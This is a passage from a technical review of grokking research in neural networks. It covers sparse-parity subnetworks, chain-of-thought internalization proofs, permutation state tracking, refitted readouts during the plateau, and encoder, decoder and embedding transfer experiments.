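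Another of their experiments complicates the division between representation and readout. They built MLPs whose hidden units square their inputs, so one layer can multiply at most two bits together. To compute a four-bit parity, the network must first multiply pairs of bits and then multiply the results. The first layer gets an average gradient of exactly zero when it is trained by itself, because no product of two bits is correlated with the label. But a network with two hidden layers, the first with two units and the second with one, learned the task in all ten runs when the layers were trained together. The useful features could form only because later layers were already passing back information about how to combine them.

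### The sparse subnetwork at grokking

Barak and colleagues' MLPs also grokked when they were trained on a fixed training set of intermediate size. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examined which hidden units controlled a network's answers before and after grokking. The network was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, trained on 1,000 examples to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 40.

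At each checkpoint, they removed as many units as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights. The number of remaining units fell by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalize. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

Three bits have eight possible combinations, so in a network with eight units, each unit might detect one combination. Merrill and colleagues also give a way to compute the parity with six units. They suggest that the networks use some variant of these two designs, but they infer this from the number of units and did not work out what each unit computes. A four-unit solution also exists, but none of the five runs produced it.

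The team then traced the final units back through training. The weights of these units were about as large as those of other units until slightly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while the rest decayed. Soon this small subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's predictions. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training set and a sparse one that generalizes.

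This looks more abrupt than the growth Barak and colleagues saw, but the two results are compatible. Merrill and colleagues measured the overall size of each unit's 40 incoming weights. Three of those weights could grow for a long time before the total changed much, especially if weight decay was shrinking the other 37. The experiment is therefore good evidence of when the takeover happened, but weak evidence that nothing useful had formed earlier.

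In a side experiment with transformers, Merrill and colleagues found that the "memorizing" phase can include some generalization. Before grokking modular addition, the networks already got some unseen pairs right. The number they got right matched the number of unseen pairs (a, b) for which (b, a) was in the training set, which suggests they had learned that order doesn't matter. On division, where order does matter, accuracy on unseen pairs was near zero before grokking.

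### Supervising the intermediate steps

A transformer can learn much larger parities if its training data include the intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split the calculation into a tree of two-bit parities. With 8 relevant bits among 16, the model first computes the parities of four pairs, combines these into two results, and combines those into the answer. There are 12,870 possible sets of 8 bits, but only 120 possible pairs for each of the first four steps.

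In their one-layer transformer, attention averages the values at different positions, and a fixed function φ turns the average into an output. It satisfies

φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1

If the model attends equally to two values a and b, their average is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they match. φ maps this average to their product ab, so the model only has to learn where to attend.

At the start, attention is spread evenly and the average is close to 0, where φ is nearly quadratic. The gradient for each attention weight therefore contains products of two inputs. For a supervised step, the product of the correct pair matches the target exactly, so the gradient is larger at those two positions. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single update can learn the whole tree if training supplies the correct results of earlier steps. When the only target is the final 8-bit parity, no product of two input bits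 is correlated with it.

They also prove that, without supervised steps, no gradient-based method can learn the task in a limited polynomial number of updates. The proof assumes that the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the input length, so it does not contradict the successes on three-bit parity. The proof also allows small worst-case errors in the gradients.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) similarly reports that training on written-out steps lets transformers learn parity from exponentially fewer examples, with attention concentrated on the few positions each step needs. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) presents an analysis in which a transformer learns all the steps of a parity at once when it trains by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and one after another when it trains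 on worked examples.

### Moving the steps into hidden states

Two proofs from 2026 show that a transformer can later do the calculation without writing out the steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, use one layer for each level of the tree. In the first stage of training, the model sees the correct intermediate results. In each later stage, zeros replace another level of the tree, and the next layer learns to continue the calculation from there. By the end, the model receives only the input bits and gives the answer directly.

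In their experiment, a four-layer model learned the parity of 16 bits hidden among 30, one of about 145 million possible sets. The loss jumped whenever a level disappeared, then fell back to near zero, and final accuracy was 100 percent. In every layer, attention had settled on the two values that each step needs, so this network does use the partial parities as intermediate steps. But the design helps a great deal, because fixed gates assign each layer to its level of the tree, a special mask limits where attention can go, and training rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after each update.

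Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for a single layer with a simplified form of attention. Their steps are the running parities of the bits at the hidden positions. If the hidden positions in 10110 are the first, third and fourth, those bits are 1, 1 and 1, and the running parities are 1, 0 and 1. The model is first trained with all of these steps, which are then removed one at a time from the beginning. At each stage, the model already computes the previous running parity from the input and only has to find one more relevant bit.

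The finished model forms a weighted sum of the relevant bits, and a fixed function outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. It does not go through the steps it learned from, so a probe for the running parities might not find them.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested more ordinary transformers on modular counters, which start from a number and add 15 to 25 others mod m. Four-layer transformers failed when they trained only on the final total. They succeeded when they trained on every running total, and many still gave the right final total after training gradually removed the intermediate totals. At a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones, which suggests that the networks did not store one running total per layer.

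Networks internalized the prime moduli 11 and 13 less often than 14, 15 and 16. This may be because a counter mod 15 can be split into counters mod 3 and mod 5, while a counter mod 13 cannot be split. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent the splittable counters with a narrower MLP, but they leave open whether trained networks do so.

However, the networks that gave the total directly were much less reliable than those that wrote out every step when tested on sequences from a different distribution. Good accuracy on familiar data therefore did not guarantee that a network had learned the exact rule.

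These results help to explain why direct training plateaus. The same architecture can represent the answer, and gradient descent can learn it with a different training method, so the main obstacle is finding the right features. The same is true of MLPs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained an MLP on the parity of 12 hidden bits out of 25, with a tenth of the labels flipped. It failed when given only the input bits, but succeeded when given the partial parities as extra inputs that were then gradually set to zero.

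### Permutation parity in state tracking

Some transformers learn parity early as a partial answer to a larger problem. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the parity of the current order depends only on the number of odd permutations so far. This task has no hidden bits, and the training target at every position works much like a supervised intermediate step.

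The models learned one of two methods. In the associative method, each layer combines the results for neighbouring stretches of the sequence, so the stretch each hidden state covers roughly doubles with each layer. In the parity-associative method, early layers compute the parity of the current order, and later layers build up the remaining information as in the associative method.

Linear probes can distinguish the two kinds of model. In both, a probe for the exact order becomes accurate only gradually with depth, but in parity-associative models a probe for parity succeeds at a much earlier layer. Around the second layer of one such model for three objects, the probe for the exact order gave the right answer a probability of about one third. This is expected if the hidden state contained only the parity, since three of the six orders share each parity. In associative models, probes either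 could not read parity from any layer or could read it only from the last.

The models' attention patterns support this reading. In parity-associative models, some early heads attend mostly to odd permutations, which are the ones a model would have to count. For three objects, the two clearest heads attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90 and 86 percent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in an associative model did so at more than 3 percent. Li and colleagues also found that replacing hidden states with those from other sequences could give the output the wrong parity while keeping other information about the order.

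The two methods also differ early in training. Parity-associative models first learned to output orders with the right parity over the full 100 permutations, and only then learned the exact orders. In associative models, parity accuracy and exact accuracy rose together. The parity-associative models resemble the networks of Chughtai and colleagues, which learned the sign of a permutation long before the representation that most of their final performance depended on.

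Learning parity early did not lead to better generalization. The associative models tended to converge faster and stay accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed right at lengths where the exact order, which they had learned later, was already wrong. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five were perfect on 25 permutations, but only the two associative models generalized when the length rose to 50.

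Which method a model learns depends partly on chance, because changing only the order of the training data could change the method. The starting weights and architecture matter more than size. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they were pretrained and the parity-associative method if they weren't, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained. Li and colleagues could also get pretrained Pythia models to consistently learn the parity-associative method by first training them to predict only the parity.

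## Refitting the output layer during the plateau

Refitting the output layer tests whether a network's hidden states contain the answer itself, while a parity probe tests for only one part of it. At each checkpoint, researchers freeze the hidden states, fit a new linear readout to them, and compare its held-out accuracy with the network's own. They fit the readout using only the network's training examples, so it has no extra information.

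The fit needs a penalty on large weights. During the plateau, the network's own readout already gets every training example right, so a refit without a penalty could reproduce the same memorized answers. Chou and colleagues train a new final layer for 200 passes over the training set with strong weight decay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use ridge regression, which finds the weights B that minimize

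Σ_x ‖Bᵀh(x) − t(x)‖² + τ‖B‖²

where h(x) is the hidden state for training example x, t(x) is a target vector that singles out the right answer, and τ is the strength of the penalty.

### How far the representation develops before accuracy rises

Chou and colleagues trained an MLP and a one-layer transformer on each of three tasks: addition mod 113, composing permutations of five objects, and the parity of three bits hidden among 40. For addition they used each unordered pair only once, so a network could not answer 5 + 3 by memorizing 3 + 5.

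A refit's accuracy depends on the best direction it can find, so it may not reflect changes in the rest of the representation. The team therefore relied mainly on a measure called critical dimension. They projected the hidden states for two different answers onto random subspaces. A flat boundary can usually separate the two groups when the subspace has many dimensions, but usually can't when it has few. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which the groups are separable in half of the random projections. A low value means many different readouts could separate the answers.

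For example, if two parallel, elongated clouds of points get longer, the best boundary still runs between them and is just as accurate. But the clouds now overlap when seen from most other directions, so the critical dimension rises.

In all six combinations of task and network, the critical dimension fell gradually through training. Between 20 and 80 percent of the fall on training examples came before held-out accuracy started to rise, as did 5 to 50 percent of the fall on held-out examples. Chou and colleagues counted the rise as starting when held-out accuracy passed 5 percent of its final value or, for sparse parity, when it passed 60 percent.

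The held-out figures are more informative, because a network that is only memorizing also learns to separate its training examples by answer. Both ranges include changes from before the network had fitted its training set, so they overstate how much happened during the plateau. The sparse-parity transformer adds little evidence, since it clearly grokked with only one of three seeds.

Chou and colleagues also conclude that the readout's updates favour the training examples during the plateau. They measured how much more alike hidden states are for examples with the same answer than for examples with different answers. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that this alignment is proportional to how fast a new readout would start to learn. Alignment was higher on training examples than on held-out ones. The gap was typically widest after the network had fitted its training set and before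 held-out accuracy rose, and it shrank as the network generalized.

However, this measure uses only hidden states and labels, not the readout's weights. The gap therefore means that the hidden states of training examples already cluster by answer, while those of held-out examples cluster less or not at all. That is a bias in the representation as much as in the readout, and it is at least as consistent with the structure forming late as with the model using it late.

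Chou and colleagues also froze the hidden states of networks trained on addition and fitted a new readout for subtraction, a − b mod 113. Late in training, this readout was more accurate on unseen pairs for networks that had grokked addition than for networks that had learned it without a delay. The MLP did substantially better on this test than the transformer.

The refit gave a very different result in one well-known example of grokking on images of handwritten digits. The network started with weights six times their usual size and trained on only 1,000 images. During its plateau, the refit's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the representation worse. The network ended near 80 percent accuracy, on a task where much simpler methods reach 98 percent. A representation can therefore either worsen or improve during a long delay in the accuracy curve.

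### The lazy-to-rich account

Chou and colleagues present their results as a refinement of the theory in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023). In this theory, a network first fits its training set with nearly its initial features and learns better ones only later. The idea is influential. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) describes a series of theoretical papers that converge on late feature learning, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) presents it as the theoretical description of grokking.

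In lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output f for an input x is almost a linear function of the change in weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features for x, and the network only learns a coefficient for each. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

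Multiplying the network's output by a large number α makes training lazier, because small changes in the weights then have a large effect on the output. The network can fit its training set before its features have changed much.

Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer network that learns the square of one weighted sum of D inputs. The network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize with its initial features, but only on the order of D if it learns better ones. If the training set is between these sizes, the network can fit it early with the initial features and generalize later, after learning better ones. The theory thus has three conditions for grokking: the initial features suit the task poorly, the training set is neither too small nor too large, and training starts out lazy.

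In their experiments, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the transformer design of Nanda and colleagues. They also found grokking in a network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Because its weights grew during training, the slow shrinking of a memorized solution cannot explain that case. The two-layer network still grokked when they fixed all its readout weights at 1, so a slowly changing readout cannot have caused the delay there.

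Read strictly, the theory predicts that the critical dimension stays flat until held-out accuracy starts to rise. It fell earlier in every combination that Chou and colleagues tested, so these networks do not switch suddenly from fixed features to learned ones. But the linear approximation becomes exact only as α goes to infinity. At any finite α, features can change slowly from the start, and this slow learning is still enough to delay generalization. The low end of the held-out range, 5 percent, is also close to what the strict reading predicts.

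One of Chou and colleagues' own controls supports the theory. Using the same amount of training data, they eliminated grokking in the modular-addition transformer by lowering its initial output scale from 2 to 0.3 and adjusting the learning rate to match. So their data contradict a sudden switch, but not the more general claim that slow feature learning causes the delay.

### A refit that leads the network by 3,000 updates

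The clearest example of late use comes from Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, who trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on addition mod 31. (This is Akash Kumar, not the Tanishq Kumar of the lazy-to-rich paper.) Each network was trained on 768 of the 961 pairs. Apart from weight decay, every update moved the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient, so the weights could keep moving even when the loss barely changed.

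Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used earlier runs to choose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000, then trained 20 new networks. Throughout the window, all 20 got every training pair right, and the training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Meanwhile, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent.

The refitted output layer reached high held-out accuracy much earlier than the network's own output layer. By update 6,000, the refit was above 70 percent in every run, while no network was above 5.7 percent. By update 6,500, the refit had passed 90 percent in all 20 runs. The networks first reached 90 percent between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later.

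To see how the features changed, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured their Fourier fraction. This is the share of the hidden units' variance, summed over all units, that remains when each unit's activity is replaced by its average over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum mod p. In terms of the earlier probe analysis, it is the between-class share of the variance, with the correct answers as the classes. It is also the share of Fourier power in waves that depend only on a + b.

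A unit that computes cos(w_k(a + b)) has a Fourier fraction of 1. A unit that computes cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) has a fraction of 0, because both waves cancel when averaged over all pairs with the same sum. Squaring that second unit gives

1 + ½cos(2w_k a) + ½cos(2w_k b) + cos(w_k(a + b)) + cos(w_k(a − b))

The variances of the four waves are 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, and only the third wave depends on a + b alone. The Fourier fraction is therefore 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. Even an ideal network built from such units would score 0.4, so a value well below 1 does not mean the features are poor.

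In the 20 runs, the fraction of variance that depends on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over the window, mostly because other variation shrank. The variance that depends on a + b grew by only 22 to 31 percent, while the total variance fell to about a fifth of its starting value. This resembles the cleanup phase in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, except that here it happened while the training loss was nearly flat.

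The shrinkage also makes the refit harder to interpret. The penalty τ was fixed, so its effect depended on the size of the features. The refit's early success could reflect a change in what the features encode, a change in their scale, or both.

The behaviour also depended on careful tuning. One-hidden-layer networks with p = 47 or more still misclassified some training pairs during the comparable part of training. At p = 23, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan preregistered a test that required held-out accuracy to reach 90 percent without a fall in training loss in at least 18 of 20 runs. Only 10 passed. When they repeated the test with a 50 percent target, all 20 new runs passed.

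### Two theorems with constructed starting points

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that a network can keep a nearly flat training loss while its features change and its held-out accuracy recovers. Both theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer whose starting weights are designed for the proof.

In the first theorem, p is at least 101 and the training set contains the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square mod p. (For p = 7, those differences would be 1, 2 and 4.) This is just under half of all pairs. The starting network has three groups of hidden units:

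- A core classifies every training pair correctly by a small margin.
- A second group is active only on held-out pairs, where it pushes the answers in the wrong direction.
- A third group has no effect on the answers, but adds variation unrelated to a + b.

As the second and third groups decay, held-out accuracy goes from 0 to 100 percent and the Fourier fraction rises by almost 0.10. The training loss stays within 0.0201 of its value for uniform guessing. Early on, the refit also gets every held-out pair wrong, so this theorem does not describe a model that already has a good representation and lacks only a readout.

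In the second theorem, each pair enters the training set at random with probability 4/5, and p must be large enough, although the proof gives no explicit threshold. With high probability over the choice of training pairs, the training loss stays within 5 percent of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily low. The network becomes accurate only at the end of the window, but refitting its output layer makes it accurate from the first update onward.

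This is possible because the network starts with p²(p − 1)² hidden units, or about 102 million for p = 101, whose activities can already be combined to give any function of a and b. Training therefore adds no new information to the features and only changes which of the many possible readouts ridge regression selects. The theorem shows that late use can occur in principle, but it does so with a representation so rich that being able to read an answer from it is little evidence of learning. Kutluozen and colleagues raise a similar objection about random features.

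Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights reaches such a state. The 20 runs at p = 31 started from random weights, but the theorems do not cover them.

### Transformers and the choice of refit

In transformers, the result of refitting the output layer depends on the kind of refit. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained one-layer transformers, similar to Nanda's, on 25 percent of the pairs for p = 89 and 20 percent for p = 113. During training, they multiplied the scores by a number that slowly fell from 2 towards 1, which made the network less confident. As a result, the training loss rose by about a third, while held-out accuracy improved and the networks still got every training pair right. All ten runs at each prime met the researchers' criteria for this pattern. When the multiplier stayed constant, the loss fell as usual, so the falling multiplier caused the rise.

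Some results cover only held-out pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also held out. This matters because, when the networks with p = 113 first fitted their training set, they were right on 28 percent of the held-out pairs whose mirror image was in that set, but on only 0.06 percent of the others.

The table shows how many updates before the network each of four readouts reached 50 percent accuracy on the harder pairs. The values are medians, and a negative value means that the readout reached 50 percent after the network did.

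| Readout | p = 89 | p = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge refit, all frequencies | −780 | −1,310 |
| Ridge refit, 8 strongest frequencies | +560 | +860 |
| Network's own scores, same 8 frequencies | +520 | +810 |
| Logistic regression | +20 | +30 |

The plain ridge refit, which led by thousands of updates in the smaller networks, trailed the transformer in every run. Its targets give equal weight to all 56 frequencies for p = 113. At that stage, the transformer's last hidden state contained useful information about held-out pairs at only about 7 to 13 frequencies. At the other frequencies, the refit picked up memorized patterns that worked on the training pairs but worsened predictions on held-out pairs.

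Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then kept only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs, which can be selected without held-out data. The refit now led the network in all 20 runs. The network's own scores, when restricted to the same frequencies, also did so in all 20 runs, and by almost as much. The network was therefore already producing the signal that the filtered refit used, mixed with leftover memorization. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that keeping only the key frequencies made their networks more accurate at intermediate checkpoints.

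The logistic regression was practically level with the network, since the team fitted it only every 200 updates. It is the closest of the four readouts to the refit that Chou and colleagues use. A researcher who used only logistic regression would conclude that the representation and the answers improved together, while one who used only the plain ridge refit would conclude that the network was better than its features.

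In the one-hidden-layer networks, the plain refit worked because the features were spread over all frequencies. In three runs that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan re-examined, with p = 31, 61 and 101, every frequency carried useful information while the network's held-out accuracy was still below 5 percent. Keeping only eight frequencies made the refit slower in these networks. Theories of how frequencies compete during training would have to explain why transformers concentrate on a few frequencies.

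The Fourier fraction also depends on where it is measured. At p = 113, it rose by about 0.8 in the transformer's final hidden state but ended at only 0.03 to 0.04 in the MLP units just before that state.

### Why the network's own readout lags

A refit shows how accurate a readout of the hidden states could be, but not why the network's own readout is less accurate. One possible reason is that the readout learns slowly. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks on addition mod 101 from random weights, with the readout's step size 30 to 100 times smaller than in the runs at p = 31. By update 40,000, the refit got every held-out pair right in all 20 runs, while the networks themselves got only 25 to 47 percent right. The networks still got a few training pairs wrong, so this was not strict grokking, but it shows that a slow readout can keep held-out accuracy low even when the hidden states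 contain good features.

In the transformers, leftover memorization is a better explanation, because filtering the scores helped without refitting. A linear refit also cannot test explanations that involve a larger readout, such as the decoder that Gomezjurado suspects causes the delay in the Collatz model.

Installing the refitted readout in the network tests more directly whether the network could have used it. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) did this in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, using image classifiers trained on partly shuffled labels. The accuracy of such networks on correctly labelled test images rises at first, then falls as they memorize the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a new readout from the main direction of each class's hidden states, without minimizing errors on the training labels. Late in training, this readout often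 did much better than the original network.

The kind of refit mattered here too. Logistic regression usually did worse than the new readout, especially when many labels were wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that logistic regression does worse because it is optimized to fit the wrong labels, just as the network is.

Replacing the network's output weights with the new readout raised test accuracy at once in many cases, with no further training. ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, was the main exception. When the readout was installed at epoch 40 and training continued for 60 more epochs on the same shuffled labels, the gain shrank in many cases and in one became a loss. A good readout was available to these networks, but training did not reliably keep it. In modular addition, where every training label is correct, continued training eventually leads to the general solution instead.

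## Interventions on the representation

Probes and refits measure a representation without changing it. To test whether the representation causes the delay, researchers can swap it for another, delete part of it or supply a better one, then see whether the network generalizes sooner or answers differently.

### Exchanging encoders and decoders

The first version of Gomezjurado's Collatz paper used such experiments to argue that the decoder causes the delay. Three of them started from a fully trained base-8 model:

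- An encoder transplant freezes the trained encoder and trains a fresh decoder to work with it.
- A decoder transplant freezes the trained decoder and trains a fresh encoder.
- A decoder rewind freezes the trained encoder, returns the decoder to its weights from step 2,000 and trains only the decoder from there.

In the main run, the encoder transplant reached 70 percent held-out accuracy at step 24,000. A model trained from scratch needed 66,000 steps, 2.75 times as many. The gain was largest on odd numbers, where the model has to handle carries. The decoder transplant's accuracy declined over training. The rewound model improved immediately, reached 91.9 percent by step 22,000 and ended at 97.6 percent, while joint training of both parts reached 86.1 percent in the same number of steps.

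The rewind is weaker evidence for the late-use explanation than it seems. At step 2,000, the ordinary and rewound models have the same decoder weights and differ mainly in that the rewound model's encoder is fully trained and frozen. Only the rewound model improved immediately, so the encoder's later training probably mattered, unless freezing the encoder was what helped.

The encoder transplant has the same problem. Starting with a trained encoder saved 42,000 of the 66,000 steps, which suggests that much of the delay came from training the encoder, although the decoder still needed 24,000 steps. But the trained encoder may also have done some of the decoder's computation. It was trained alongside a decoder that learned to give right answers, so its hidden states may already contain carries or output digits.

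The decoder transplant did worst of all, although supplying a trained decoder should have removed the delay if the decoder were the only slow part. One likely reason is that a trained decoder can read only the code its old encoder used, which a fresh encoder would have to reproduce. The failure is therefore weak evidence about which part is slow.

The encoder also mattered when Gomezjurado moved it between tasks. With a frozen encoder from a model trained on greatest common divisors, a new Collatz decoder reached only 9.5 percent and stayed there for 178,000 steps. In the other direction, a frozen Collatz encoder gave 63.2 percent on greatest common divisors, compared with 72.6 percent for a model trained from scratch. The two tasks use different input formats, which may explain the poor transfer, but a six-layer decoder could not make up for an unsuitable encoder.

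The decoder may also affect the delay. Joint training reached 80 percent accuracy on odd numbers at step 44,000 with a one-layer decoder and at step 102,000 with a four-layer decoder. The four-layer decoder's final accuracy was about one percentage point higher, while decoders with two and six layers stayed below 90 percent. The results show no consistent trend with decoder depth, so some of the differences may be chance variation between runs.

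### The extra seeds

Gomezjurado repeated three of the conditions with two more seeds for the training data. The final accuracies were:

| Condition | Main run | Seed 10 | Seed 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts from scratch | 86.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Trained encoder, fresh decoder | 92.4% | 54.4% | 93.6% |
| Trained encoder, rewound decoder | 97.6% | 62.0% | 95.9% |

In both extra seeds, training from scratch ended with the highest accuracy. Its average over the three runs was 92.3 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for the rewinds and 80.1 percent for the transplants. The advantage in final accuracy seen in the main run therefore did not replicate.

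The early speedup was more consistent than the final accuracy. All three transplants and two of the three rewinds made rapid progress at first. Both poor final results came from seed 10, although joint training with that seed reached 94.4 percent. A frozen encoder may therefore help the decoder learn faster at first but limit what the model can eventually learn from a particular training set.

The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 53.0 to 55.7 percent for the worst transplant. That interval covers only the uncertainty from testing on 5,000 integers. The differences between seeds are far larger, and three runs are too few to estimate them well.

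### Testing the encoder from step 2,000

None of these experiments used an early encoder, so they don't test the claim that the encoder was already good enough at step 2,000. The encoder was still changing long after that, since the probe for the fourth binary digit kept improving until about step 130,000.

A direct test would be to freeze the encoder at step 2,000 and train a fresh decoder on its hidden states, using the same training integers. If the original decoder was just late to use structure the encoder already had, the fresh decoder should learn about as fast as one paired with the fully trained encoder and reach similar accuracy. If it learns much more slowly, part of the delay came from the encoder, which was still learning. Repeating the test with encoders from steps 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 would show when the encoder becomes good enough for a fresh decoder to learn quickly.

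The test would also need a frozen, untrained encoder as a control. Even random layers pass on the input digits, and a six-layer decoder might learn the whole calculation from those. If the decoder did equally well with the untrained encoder, success with the step-2,000 encoder would not show that early training had produced anything useful. Each condition would need more than three seeds because the existing results vary so much.

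Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, fitted new linear readouts to frozen hidden states from five runs on addition mod 113. During memorization, these readouts were right on 0.02 to 1.12 percent of held-out pairs, close to guessing. After grokking, they were right on at least 99.4 percent. The team sampled one memorizing checkpoint per run, so the result doesn't show when the useful structure formed between these two stages. A linear readout is also much weaker than Gomezjurado's decoder.

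### Swaps across a single update

Swapping parts between two networks is more informative when the networks are nearly identical. Some of the networks that Janati and colleagues trained lost their accuracy after grokking. In five runs, they saved checkpoints immediately before and after the update that caused the failure, then combined the hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from the other.

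The readout from before a collapse still got 91 to 100 percent of held-out pairs right when applied to hidden states from after it. The readout from after the collapse did badly even on the earlier hidden states, so the damage was in the readout. New linear readouts fitted to hidden states from failed checkpoints recovered at least 98.2 percent accuracy. In these collapses, the network still had a good representation while it gave wrong answers. But the collapses happened after grokking, so they don't show that the same is true during the original plateau.

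In four other runs, the team rescaled the hidden states and corrected a rounding problem in the loss. These networks also failed after grokking, but the swaps showed that the damage was in the embeddings. The method can therefore locate a fault on either side.

Readouts and hidden states also become specific to each other. When two copies of a network were trained separately for longer, each copy's readout failed on the other's hidden states, even after filtering left only the waves that depend on a + b. This supports the explanation that the Collatz decoder transplant failed because the fresh encoder did not match the old decoder's code.

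### Erasing the parity direction

Gomezjurado also removed parity from the encoder's hidden states without any retraining. If u is the direction of the parity probe's weights, scaled to length 1, each hidden state h becomes

h − (h · u)u

This sets the component along u to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. The decoder then answers from the altered states.

Erasing this direction lowered accuracy most at step 18,000, by 8.2 percentage points. By step 22,000 the drop was only 0.3 points, and it stayed negligible. The decoder therefore used this direction to some extent early on. Gomezjurado suggests that it later relied on a more distributed representation of parity.

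The decoder still needed parity at the end, even though erasing the direction had little effect. Without parity, a model could not tell whether to halve n or compute 3n + 1, and would get about half of all inputs wrong. Parity must have survived in other directions, as it did in Jiang's bit-string experiment, so erasing one direction gives only a lower limit on how much the decoder uses parity. The paper reports no comparison with erasing a random direction, which would show how much of the 8.2 points comes from simply disturbing the hidden states.

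### Embeddings from a smaller network

If networks generalize late because suitable embeddings form late, a network that starts with such embeddings should generalize sooner. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni et al., 2025) first tested this with ready-made embeddings for addition mod 113. A feed-forward network that received each number as a list of sines and cosines generalized at the same time as it fitted the training pairs. The network grokked after a delay when each number had its own arbitrary symbol, and also when it used embeddings from an OpenAI text model, which contain general information about numbers. With binary digits, it improved steadily on addition but not on multiplication.

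The team then took embeddings from a smaller network trained on the same data. They multiplied its embedding table by a random matrix to fit the larger network, then kept training both the table and the matrix as part of that network. In one test, they gave an eight-layer transformer embeddings from a small feed-forward network that was only 30 percent accurate on held-out pairs. The transformer generalized with little delay, and training both networks took about a fifth of the computing time the transformer needed alone.

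A two-layer transformer with transferred embeddings reached 95 percent held-out accuracy 46 epochs after it reached 95 percent training accuracy. With GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 epochs.

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one missing for Collatz. They saved a small network's embeddings at eight points from epoch 100 to epoch 2,000 and trained a larger network from each. The larger network generalized almost perfectly, with little delay, only when the embeddings were saved after the small network had left the plateau and grokked. This supports the view that the structure forms late, at least for tasks in which every number is a single token and the embeddings start with no arithmetic structure.

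The embeddings became useful before the small network's answers were mostly right. We can see how this can happen in a simpler task, where the label is the product of two bits hidden among thousands of noisy coordinates. Computing the label takes four hidden units, so a network with three can be at most 75 percent accurate, but its units still pick out the two relevant bits. Xu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a wider network that starts from these units generalizes almost perfectly after a single update.

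The frozen addition embeddings that Furuta and colleagues tested on subtraction also sped up grokking on formulas such as 2a + b and 2a − 3b, which are hard to learn from scratch when training on 30 percent of the pairs.

### Adding Fourier features

In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) tested how much Fourier features help a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113. They wrote sines and cosines at five frequencies into some coordinates of the starting embeddings and left the other coordinates random. They also tested a "sphere" design that rescales every hidden state and each answer's readout weights to length 1, multiplies the scores by 10 and uses no weight decay.

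The table shows how many of ten runs passed 95 percent held-out accuracy within 50,000 epochs, and the average epoch at which the successful runs did so.

| Design | Starting embeddings | Successful runs | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with weight decay | random | 2 | 44,100 |
| Ordinary, with weight decay | Fourier | 8 | 28,550 |
| Ordinary, no weight decay | Fourier | 0 | – |
| Sphere | random | 10 | 1,240 |
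| Sphere | Fourier | 10 | 720 |

Fourier features helped, but they did not remove the delay in the ordinary design. Xu's feed-forward network, by contrast, generalized without any delay, likely because it received only Fourier features, while these transformers also had random coordinates that they could use to memorize the training pairs.

The sphere design made a much larger difference without supplying any arithmetic structure. Hampton and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of its four parts, starting from random embeddings. With weight decay, rescaling the hidden states cut the average time to generalize by a factor of 8 to 37. The fastest combination used normalized readout weights, weight decay and no extra scaling of the scores, and its networks generalized after 660 epochs on average. The networks must have formed their representations within that time, so forming them does not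 inherently take tens of thousands of epochs.

Some networks generalized without rescaling their hidden states, but none that rescaled them did so when both weight decay and readout normalization were missing. Rescaling fixes the size of the vector that reaches the readout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of putting hidden states on a sphere from the effect of limiting the size of the scores. The lazy-to-rich theory also connects limiting the size of the scores with the delay.

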